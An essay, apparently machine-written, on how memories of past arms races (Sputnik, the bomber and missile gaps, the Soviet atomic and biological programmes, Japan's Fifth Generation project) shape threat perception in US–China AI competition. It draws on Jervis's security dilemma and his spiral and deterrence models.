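# Historical memory of arms races and threat perception in AI competition

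## What historical memory, threat perception and an arms race are

In January 2025 Chuck Schumer, who led the Democrats in the US Senate, gave a short speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about an announcement from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" for America, and that the country would fall behind if Congress did not lead the way. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and many Americans took it as proof that their rival had pulled ahead in technology.

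The announcement concerned R1, an AI model that DeepSeek had released on 20 January. The company said that R1 compared well with the leading Western models and had needed a fraction of the money and computing power, according to *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, was still asking reporters that week whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Schumer spoke before that was settled. His longer speech, in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, begins with Sputnik and the space race that followed, which he says "America won", and ends with a call for the laws and investments that would let America win again.

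Governments and AI companies often interpret a rival's programme by comparing it to earlier races, above all the atomic bomb, Sputnik and the missile gap. For example, news of a model's test scores and price was told as a story of shock, national effort and victory borrowed from Sputnik in 1957. They might have judged the rival the same way from its chips, models and spending alone, so it is unclear what the memory of those races adds.

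### Memory, record, analogy and lesson

Historical memory is the shared and simplified account of a past event that a group uses to interpret the present. The historical record is what historians can establish about the event from evidence, and the two can differ greatly. *Memory Politics, Identity and Conflict* (Wang, 2018) describes memory as a fluid set of ideas that time, emotion and shrewd politicians keep reshaping. The Loop's *Bringing memory back into politics* points out that the political importance of a memory depends on why people invoke it, so an event that nobody has mentioned for years can become important again when someone has a use for it.

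A historical analogy is the inference that because a present case resembles a past one in some respects, it will resemble it in others. DeepSeek's model resembles Sputnik in that both came from a communist rival and surprised Americans. The inference is what a speaker concludes from that resemblance, for instance that the rival is now ahead, or that a national effort will beat it. A lesson goes further by turning the past case into a rule, such as "when a rival surprises you, spend more on science", which people can hold on to long after they have forgotten the case.

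Memories, analogies and lessons are worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways. Historians can correct a false memory. An analogy can mislead even someone who remembers the event perfectly, if a chatbot and a satellite differ in the respect that matters for the decision. A lesson can be wrong even when the analogy holds, because a single case is weak evidence for a rule and usually supports several rules that contradict each other.

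Showing that memory changes decisions is much harder than showing that politicians talk about the past. Wang quotes Andrei Markovits and Simon Reich, who found that collective memory was the biggest restraint on Germany's use of its power, and that political scientists usually avoided the subject even though any journalist in Germany could see its influence. They avoided it partly because perceptions influence a decision alongside many other causes, and the same perception can accompany quite different behaviour. Methods that might measure a memory, such as large surveys and interviews with policymakers, are mostly unavailable to anyone who studies the leaders of a closed state. This is a serious handicap in studying AI competition because one of the two states in question is China.

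### Threat perception

Threat perception is a judgement of how much harm another actor can do and how likely it is to intend that harm. "Threat" can also mean an explicit warning, such as "withdraw or we attack", but a country can feel threatened by a neighbour that has said nothing. Analysts judge capability through a material assessment, which estimates a rival's strength and plans from observable things such as weapons, chips, spending and output. Intentions are harder to judge because they cannot be observed directly and may change under a new leader.

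Memory most obviously affects threat perception when people have to guess at a rival's purposes with little direct evidence, because they will then rely on some picture of what such rivals are like. The American political scientist Robert Jervis, who spent much of his career studying how governments misread each other, wrote in *War and Misperception* (1988) that states' intentions may be impossible to determine even after the event and with all the records open. Before 1914 two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, disagreed in writing about what Germany wanted, and Jervis thought it still uncertain whether the answer that guided British policy was correct.

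A strong prior picture can also be right. Shortly after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. Most of the military officials disagreed. Vansittart was right, but Jervis found no clear sign that he had reasoned better or had more evidence than they did. Vansittart explained that he "knew the Germans better". So when a memory overrides the material assessment, we can't tell from that alone which of the two was wrong.

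Governments can misjudge each other's capabilities as well as their intentions. The historian Ernest May, whom Jervis cites, judged that before the First World War governments read each other's intentions better than their strength. Twenty-five years later, few people expected a German offensive to defeat France, as one did in 1940. In *How I Got Here*, Jervis (2020) recalled that people around him commonly accepted as "fact" the missile gap, the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles.

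AI capabilities are even harder to count. Anyone comparing navies could count battleships, notes James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, but there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a clever selection can support any story. Even people who agree on a fact can disagree about what it means. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compared how officials and internet users in the US and China discussed the Nvidia H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained its model. Nvidia had reduced the chip's performance so that it could keep selling to China under US export controls. American officials saw a leak in the controls, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, saw a failed blockade. Users of the American forum Reddit mostly talked about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek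 still depended on Nvidia's software.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's two models

Two governments that want only to be safe can still end up arming against each other. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) explains how. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each must allow for the chance that the other will turn aggressive, even if it is peaceful now. Each therefore builds up the means to protect itself, which usually also let it threaten others. The others see the threat, arm in response and come to regard the first state as hostile, which gives the first state a real reason to be afraid. This is called the security dilemma, and it is sharpest when offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones and when attack has the advantage over defence.

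In his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis asked when states can escape that dilemma. He argued that two states are more likely to cooperate when each would lose little if the other exploited it and gain little by exploiting the other, when both would gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if neither did, and when each expects the other to cooperate.

A small example makes this concrete. Two states each choose between restraint and a build-up. If both hold back, each gets 3 points; if both build, each gets 1. A state that builds while the other holds back gets 2, since it is safe but has paid for weapons it did not need, and the one that held back gets 0. Call the chance that the other side will hold back *p*. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*, so restraint is the better bet only if *p* is above one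 half. Now make it much worse to be the one caught out, −4 instead of 0. Restraint is worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and *p* has to be above five sixths. (Jervis used a harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which building alone pays best of all. There no value of *p* is high enough in a single round.)

Neither side became greedier between the first version and the second. Someone who thinks that advanced AI will bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival, has in effect moved from 0 to −4 or well beyond. Memory can have the same effect, but it can also change *p*. A government that remembers a surprise attack or a broken promise may put *p* lower without having learned anything new about its current rival.

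Jervis thought an outsider could not tell from behaviour alone whether two states were in a security dilemma, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, where whether the motives look offensive or defensive depends on how far back one traces them. At first, each side seemed to want only to keep the other in check. Later research suggested that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which seems offensive. But he cared so much about West Berlin for defensive reasons, as he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and to prop up East Germany.

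A government still has to act on some view of the matter. Jervis described the two main views in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them.

In the deterrence model, weakness encourages attack. A state makes concessions in the hope of better behaviour, but the other side concludes that its threats worked and makes more threats and demands. When the first state finally stands firm, the other does not believe it, pushes too far, and war follows. In the spiral model, each side's fear increases the other's. A state uses threats or punishment to improve the other side's behaviour, but the other side becomes frightened or angry and more hostile. The first state assumes that the punishment was too mild and adds more, until two countries with only minor differences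 are close to war.

The two models imply opposite policies, so a government that picks the wrong one makes things worse. The handout's main test is whether the other state is an aggressor and knows that it is one, in which case it will read any concession as weakness. Another test is whether the concession would add to the other side's power to take more, as conceding advanced chips plausibly would. But the first test again depends on the other state's intentions, which people often judge by analogy with a remembered war. Those who think of the 1930s and the failure to stop Hitler favor deterrence, and those who think of 1914 favor the spiral model. States have gone to war both after overestimating each other's hostility and after underestimating it.

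Memory also contributes more directly to spirals. One explanation in the handout is that states teach a flattering version of their own past, largely to build patriotism. Their citizens then don't know how their country has harmed others, so when another country complains or arms itself, they see unprovoked malice.

Teaching better history might help with a conflict of that sort, but it would do much less for what Jervis called a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology or the other side's growing power makes safety unattainable. Another handout by the same author, from MIT OpenCourseWare, uses the name "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception.

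Jervis never fully settled which model fitted the Cold War, the case he knew best. He started out with a strong bias toward deterrence, grew more sympathetic to the spiral model, and in 2020 called his conclusions "fluid". In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls his surprise on working out that the 2001 article denied that the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. Jervis wrote that article after the war had ended and many of the archives had opened, so he had far more evidence than anyone now has for deciding which model describes Washington and Beijing.

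### Arms races, and whether AI is one

Scholars usually call a weapons build-up an arms race when the parties are rivals, each builds because the other is building, and the growth is unusually fast for peacetime. Lewis writes that the idea became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors were building warships against each other. It came back with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear weapons and missiles in the 1950s and 1960s.

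AI competition clearly involves rivalry, but whether it is an arms race is disputed. Lewis objects that AI is a software tool with no particular connection to weapons, and that dozens of private companies are building it for profit, so revenue and market share are better measures of success than military ones. If he is right, spending on AI could grow extraordinarily fast and still fail the test of reciprocity, because the companies would be responding to their customers and one another. A University of Chicago thesis, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), widens the definition to include "latent" arms races over the resources behind military power, such as semiconductors, computing power and talent, and places AI mainly in that category. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a build-up of data centres counts as a build-up of arms. The same question would arise for electricity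 or any other general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy.

It also matters who is said to be racing whom. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other for customers, researchers and chips. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba also compete with each other, in an economy where firms in many industries cut prices until hardly anyone makes money. The Chinese term for this is *neijuan*, or "involution", and *Involution and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI companies have fallen into the same cycle. The two states compete too, through export controls, industrial plans and armed forces. Distant observers can easily confuse these contests. For example, people in Washington can mistake a price cut that a company in Hangzhou aims at a competitor in Beijing for a move by China.

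Statistical studies of past disputes have tended to find that a dispute is more likely to end in war if the two states were already building up arms against each other. Researchers disagree about how much more likely, and their estimates depend on what they count as an arms race. This correlation does not establish that arms races cause war, because states also arm when they expect war. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, lists arms races and conflict spirals among the ways misperception can lead to war, but also includes the failure to prepare or to deter.

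The Chicago thesis draws on historical cases and associates latent races most closely with paths to war. That is a reason for concern about competition over chips, though case studies cannot show how probable war is. The thesis finds no settled outcome for races in deployable weapons, and it finds that races both sides see as a matter of survival can even push them towards cooperation. On actual battlefields, part of AI competition already looks like a traditional arms race. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by showing what the new systems can do and spreading them. They argue that whether this makes a war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

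## Earlier technological races and what was later found about them

Once a race is over, historians can compare what a government believed about its rival with what the rival was doing. They can do this best for the American side, because the United States has declassified many of its wartime and Cold War estimates, while Russia still keeps important Soviet records closed. In most of the famous cases American officials overestimated the rival's progress, but in two others they badly underestimated it.

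### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus, and physicists in several countries soon saw that this might lead to a bomb. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter of warning to President Franklin Roosevelt, written mostly by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. Its evidence about Germany was that the country had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German diplomat worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. Both facts were true, and Germany did have a uranium project, but neither fact showed how big the project was.

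Roosevelt approved an American atomic programme in October 1941. It grew into the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. By then Germany had already dropped out of the race. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists on the German project thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons, and Hitler decided against a crash effort. Six months later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction.

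The US Army did not set up a team to investigate the German project until the autumn of 1943, two years after Roosevelt's approval. The team followed the Allied armies into Europe, and in November 1944 it found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The following April it reached the last German reactor, in a cellar at Haigerloch, which had never sustained a chain reaction. The physicist Werner Heisenberg's group had not yet achieved what Fermi's had in 1942, and Germany had no plant for making bomb material. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) therefore can't be right in its passing remark that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

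Fear of a German atomic bomb started the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had given up on building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 after hearing this, but hardly anyone followed, and the United States dropped the bomb on Japan.

The fear was out of date from mid-1942, but it was not foolish. Even the Bulletin's article, which warns against mistaken races, accepts that the scientists were right to push for the project given the little they knew in 1942. A German monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it could justify a very large effort. The same reasoning gives a government a strong motive to keep checking whether that chance still exists.

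### The bomber gap

After the Second World War, the United States had to estimate Soviet military strength even though foreigners could barely travel in the Soviet Union. In 1954 Americans first saw the Bison, a Soviet jet bomber that seemed close to their own B-52. On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American attachés in Moscow counted ten Bisons flying past, then nine, then another nine. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many as the 28 counted. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

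The usual explanation is that the same planes flew past more than once. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* puts the true number at ten, apparently the same planes each time, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten Bisons and Bears passing over the stand six times. (The Bear was a second heavy bomber, with propellers.) This is the best-known detail of the story, but Kaplan notes that nobody has ever confirmed it.

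Besides the air show, analysts had wartime German photographs of the Moscow factory that built the Bison, and used them to work out its floor space and how many aircraft it could make. They assumed two shifts of workers, a steady rise in efficiency and a future second factory, and projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American studies had also concluded that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy its presumed targets. Analysts took the match as confirmation, although the second figure depended entirely on a guess about Soviet intentions.

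Economists at the CIA used tail numbers to find a flaw in the Air Force's estimate of Soviet Bison bomber production. The Air Force believed that the factory made Bisons in batches of ten. In photographs, the economists found planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore probably making batches of five, which meant that the Soviet Union was building about half as many Bisons as the Air Force thought. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh its other beliefs, including those about Soviet aims.

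The forecasts then fell quickly. American agencies had expected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957, but the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* found only 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in operational units. It also cast doubt on the forecast of about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son and aide passed on a comparison showing that the forecast for 1960 had dropped from 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers in the 1957 annual estimate to 100–200 in the 1958 one. In the end, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

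It is less clear how much the scare changed American policy. In July 1956 the U-2 spy plane photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons, which helped the White House refuse the Air Force extra B-52s. Advocates of air power had also wanted more bombers long before the air show, though the Bison strengthened their argument. As early as January 1948, a presidential commission asked for 120 more than President Harry Truman thought advisable.

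### Sputnik

Sputnik differs from the other cases because the Soviet Union had done what people thought it had. On 26 August 1957 it announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two days later a U-2 photographed the launch site in Kazakhstan. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik into orbit. The United States was behind in both missiles and satellites. Its first attempt to launch a satellite, that December, ended in an explosion on the pad, and its first successful full-range ICBM test did not come until November 1958.

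Americans correctly concluded that a country able to orbit a satellite could also hit an American city, but they wrongly took one good rocket as a sign of a large missile force. The rocket, which American intelligence called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, its fuel had to be very cold and could not stay in the missile for long, and every launch site needed a railway and huge support facilities. Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a few while their engineers designed a smaller missile, though the SS-6 remained the main Soviet space launcher for years.

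President Dwight Eisenhower played Sputnik down, saying that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air", and his popularity plummeted. In 1958 the government set up NASA and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, and Congress voted money for science and language teaching. The government also began or sped up about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once. Better schools and research would have been useful however strong the Soviet missile force was, which is one reason Americans could remember Sputnik as a success. The case for so many weapons at once depended much more on Sputnik being a sign of a real military threat.

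According to Kaplan, the CIA's economists won their argument about bombers largely because, after Sputnik, everyone could agree that the Soviet Union had switched to missiles. No one therefore had to revise their view of Soviet aims. An estimate of November 1957 forecast that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. No solid evidence supported that figure, which Air Force intelligence had reused from the bomber forecast.

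### The missile gap

Bird and Bird also reprint a secret history in which two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, compared American forecasts of Soviet launcher numbers from late 1959 with the actual numbers. The Air Force thought the joint forecast was too low for the later years and added its own.

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
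| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and by June a CIA paper treated this as fact, although nobody had seen the missiles. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 further Soviet test flights by July 1959, but learned in August that there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the intelligence agencies dropped the idea that the Soviets were making a crash effort. The agencies kept their estimates of Soviet missile numbers high because the tests continued, and they reasoned that nobody would keep testing a missile without meaning to deploy it widely.

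By the spring of 1960, analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, but found no sign of them. The Air Force replied that American spying was missing the evidence. This was hard to refute because the U-2 had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and it became harder in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down and the flights ended. The August estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 200 ICBMs in mid-1963, the CIA expected 400, and the Air Force expected 700.

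Those differences followed the agencies' budgets quite closely. A big Soviet missile force was an argument for a big American one, which the Air Force would run. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, told the head of the CIA that CIA staff were hiding Soviet tests from him. Lanphier also took his claims to Senator Stuart Symington, who wanted to run for president. The Army and Navy's lower estimates were nearer the truth, but those services also had an interest in the numbers they gave, because they were competing with the Air Force for money.

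Interests don't fully explain the overestimates, since the CIA had no missiles to sell and still forecast far too many Soviet ones. British intelligence worked from very similar raw reports and made more accurate estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme, which suggests that assumptions mattered a good deal. But the British did not have a generally better method, because they judged Soviet medium-range missiles rather poorly. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft by a CIA official, argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it, and blamed the impression that Soviet rockets and satellites had made on everyone from analysts to the public. The CIA had a reputation to protect, but the explanation fits the timing.

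Better evidence ended the argument over Soviet missile numbers within about a year. In August 1960 a Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), dated 21 September, gave the decisive estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. The Air Force dissented once more, putting the number at about 50. One of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But much of the behaviour from which the Air Force inferred Soviet strength was a bluff to hide how few missiles the Soviets had.

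Popular accounts have since simplified the story. The Bulletin's article repeats a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, recalling his time as a nuclear planner, that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets exactly four ICBMs, but the September text gives 10 to 25 launchers. The number four comes from later analysis, including a 1963 estimate published by the State Department, in which American agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had put the SS-6 on only four launchers at one complex. By Ellsberg's count, the United States had about forty ICBMs at the time. Bird and Bird think the gap had probably favoured the Americans since 1959.

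John Kennedy had campaigned for president on the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and in 1963 he asked his national security adviser for a study of how the mistake had happened. His government kept building missiles, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 of the new Minutemen. The false estimates probably made the buildup larger and faster, but they can't have started it, because Eisenhower had given ICBMs top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik.

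### Two alarms about computing

A year after the missile gap closed, some of the same officials began to worry about Soviet computers. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had proposed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in 1948. Soviet critics first attacked it as a pseudo-science. After Stalin's death Soviet scientists took it up enthusiastically, and by 1961 some were proposing to run the whole planned economy through a national network of computer centres. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes what happened when the CIA read about this.

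John Ford, who led a CIA task force on Soviet cybernetics, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials on 15 October 1962 when news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries run by self-teaching computers. If Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished". The following February, a Hungarian émigré, George Paloczi-Horvath, warned the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that the public would soon be worrying about a "computer gap" and a "programmer gap" instead of the missile gap. He was using the missile gap as a model for a new warning less than two years after the September 1961 estimate had shown it to be false.

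Wiesner set up a panel of scientists and economists at the president's request. Kenneth Arrow, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations were already doing. Another member, the AI researcher Herbert Simon, recalled that the panel had called the CIA's report a fairy story, although an alarming conclusion would have brought his own field funding for years.

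The CIA kept issuing warnings. In 1964 its analysts reported that architects were drawing up plans for the network's headquarters in Moscow, and in 1966 they counted 350 computer centres that might become part of it. When Wiesner toured the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. The institute in charge of the network project was working in a few borrowed rooms. It got its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine that it had to install in a local high school, and its first network linked two computers.

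The CIA's analysts had treated the writings of Soviet enthusiasts as government policy. From outside, an ambitious book by scientists can look much like an approved programme, particularly in a country where the state publishes everything. But Soviet officials did not want to hand their power over the economy to computers, and they delayed the plan with reviews and reorganisations until it was abandoned. ARPA gave American AI research a great deal of money from 1963, but this is weak evidence that the United States was responding to the scare, because the official in charge, J. C. R. Licklider, had his own long-standing plans for computing.

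In the early 1980s, Americans feared a rival that was also an ally, Japan. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its Fifth Generation project in 1981 and started it in 1982. The ministry planned to spend ten years developing computers with many processors that could draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge and talk to people in ordinary language. The plan seemed believable because Japanese companies were then taking over the memory chip market after an earlier state-backed research project. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a widely read warning that Japan could come to dominate computing.

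Several countries responded. Britain set up a national research programme, and American companies that normally competed formed a joint research company in Texas. ARPA, by then called DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. Fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to fund the programme, though DARPA's managers had their own reasons for wanting it.

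The Japanese government spent about $400 million and got working computers that few customers wanted. Ordinary processors had improved so fast that special machines for logical reasoning lost their advantage, and in 1992 the ministry offered to give the software away. The American programme also missed its boldest goals, and DARPA moved money from AI to faster general-purpose computers in the late 1980s. Computers can now do much of what the ministry promised, but mostly by learning from huge amounts of data rather than by the methods it chose.

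The two alarms were mistaken in different ways. The Soviet government never adopted the plan that frightened the CIA. The Japanese government did adopt its plan, announced it and paid for it. Foreigners were right about what Japan was trying to do but wrong to assume that it would work.

### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

American officials underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never manage it. In October 1946, the CIA's analysts expected a bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, their estimate had become more specific but less accurate. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most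 probable. The analysts repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Steury attributes the error mainly to underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the richest foreign ore, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. The analysts reasoned that the Soviets had enough uranium for at most a small experimental reactor. But the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about, and were using ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium.

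The CIA had received one good clue in January 1947, when a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only in nuclear work, to extract uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw what this implied but rejected it because a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore". They trusted an old, indirect estimate of those reserves over the source's recent report.

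Analysts estimating Soviet progress also used the American project as their timetable. In June 1947 they judged the Soviets to be roughly as far along as Fermi had been in December 1942, and counted forward from there. But the Soviets had spies inside the Manhattan Project and had taken German scientists to work for them. The Soviets also knew for certain that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known in 1942.

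In September 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. The news spread so slowly inside the government that, according to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts wrote another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date just three days before Truman announced the explosion. The shock was one of the reasons for NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a massive increase in military spending. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which had produced the forecasts, was closed before the end of 1950. Its analysts had also insisted throughout that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, a judgment at least as important as the forecasts, and later research has supported them. They read Soviet intentions well but were wrong by four years about when the Soviet Union would have the bomb, whereas analysts in the missile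 gap went wrong partly because they were so sure of Soviet intentions.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Soviet leaders had meanwhile secretly decided to build a much larger programme than the one they already had. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The aim was to use genetic engineering, then new, to make bacteria and viruses that would be better weapons than any found in nature.

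The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the Soviet programme as by far the largest biological weapons programme any nation has undertaken. It had five military laboratories and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them under an apparently civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The programme's scientists developed anthrax that could resist several drugs at once. After an outbreak of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, American officials said publicly that the Soviets might be breaking the treaty banning biological weapons. They did not learn the scale of the programme until insiders defected, starting in October 1989 with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute. In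 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

The Soviets, for their part, overestimated their rival. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history, believe that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were making one too. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by spreading false stories about a secret American programme. If so, the Americans contributed to a threat that they later failed to detect.

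Fear of the United States was probably not the only cause. Soviet biology was far behind the West after decades of political interference, and Zilinskas describes scientists who "play the military card" to get genetic engineering into the country. Nobody can yet say how much each motive mattered. The Soviet documents are still secret, and most of the people who have talked worked for Biopreparat, where even managers lacked the clearance to know why the leadership made its decision.

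### Why the cases give no error rate

Governments overestimated the rival in five of these cases and underestimated it in two, with Sputnik somewhere in between. These counts are not a reliable measure of how often fears about a rival are wrong, because seven cases are very few and they are not independent. Forecasters took the figure of 500 for missiles from the bomber forecast, many of the same people made both forecasts, and people alarmed about cybernetics borrowed language from the missile gap.

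The bigger problem is that people remember the missile gap and the bomb that came four years earlier than predicted, but forget the estimates that were about right. The September 1961 document that ended belief in the missile gap also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, aimed mostly at Europe, and the new evidence strongly supported what American analysts had already believed about them. Soviet leaders in the 1940s correctly believed that the United States was building an atomic bomb, but no one describes that belief as a scare.

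Underestimates may also be missing from the list because nobody has found out about them. Without the defectors, outside knowledge of the Soviet biological programme might still amount to a few suspicions about one anthrax outbreak. Whether a case counts as an overestimate or an underestimate also depends on whose estimate is used. In June 1961 the Army and Navy thought that the Soviets had only "a few" ICBMs, while the Air Force thought that they had at least 120. American forecasts of the Soviet missile force were then too low for much of the 1960s, so the errors went in both directions even within one rivalry. People who cite these cases in today's arguments over AI mostly choose from the following list.

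| Case | Belief at the time | What happened | When the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany might get the bomb first | Germany decided against a crash effort in June 1942 | 1944–45 |
| Bomber gap | About 800 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1960 | Fewer than 100 Bisons in total and about 100 Bears in service | 1956–58 |
| Sputnik | A Soviet lead in rockets meant a large missile force soon | The lead was real, but the rocket made a poor weapon | 1961 |
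| Missile gap | 140–200 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | Four launchers | 1961, with the exact number later |
| Soviet cybernetics | Computers might be running Soviet industry by 1970 | Officials blocked the plan, and no national network appeared | From 1963 |
| Fifth Generation | Japan might come to dominate computing | Working machines with few customers | By 1992 |
| Soviet atomic test | Mid-1953 the most probable date | 29 August 1949 | September 1949 |
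| Soviet biological weapons | Possible breaches of the 1972 treaty, on an unknown scale | Five military laboratories and nearly 50 other sites | 1989–92 |

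## The argument for getting ahead of China

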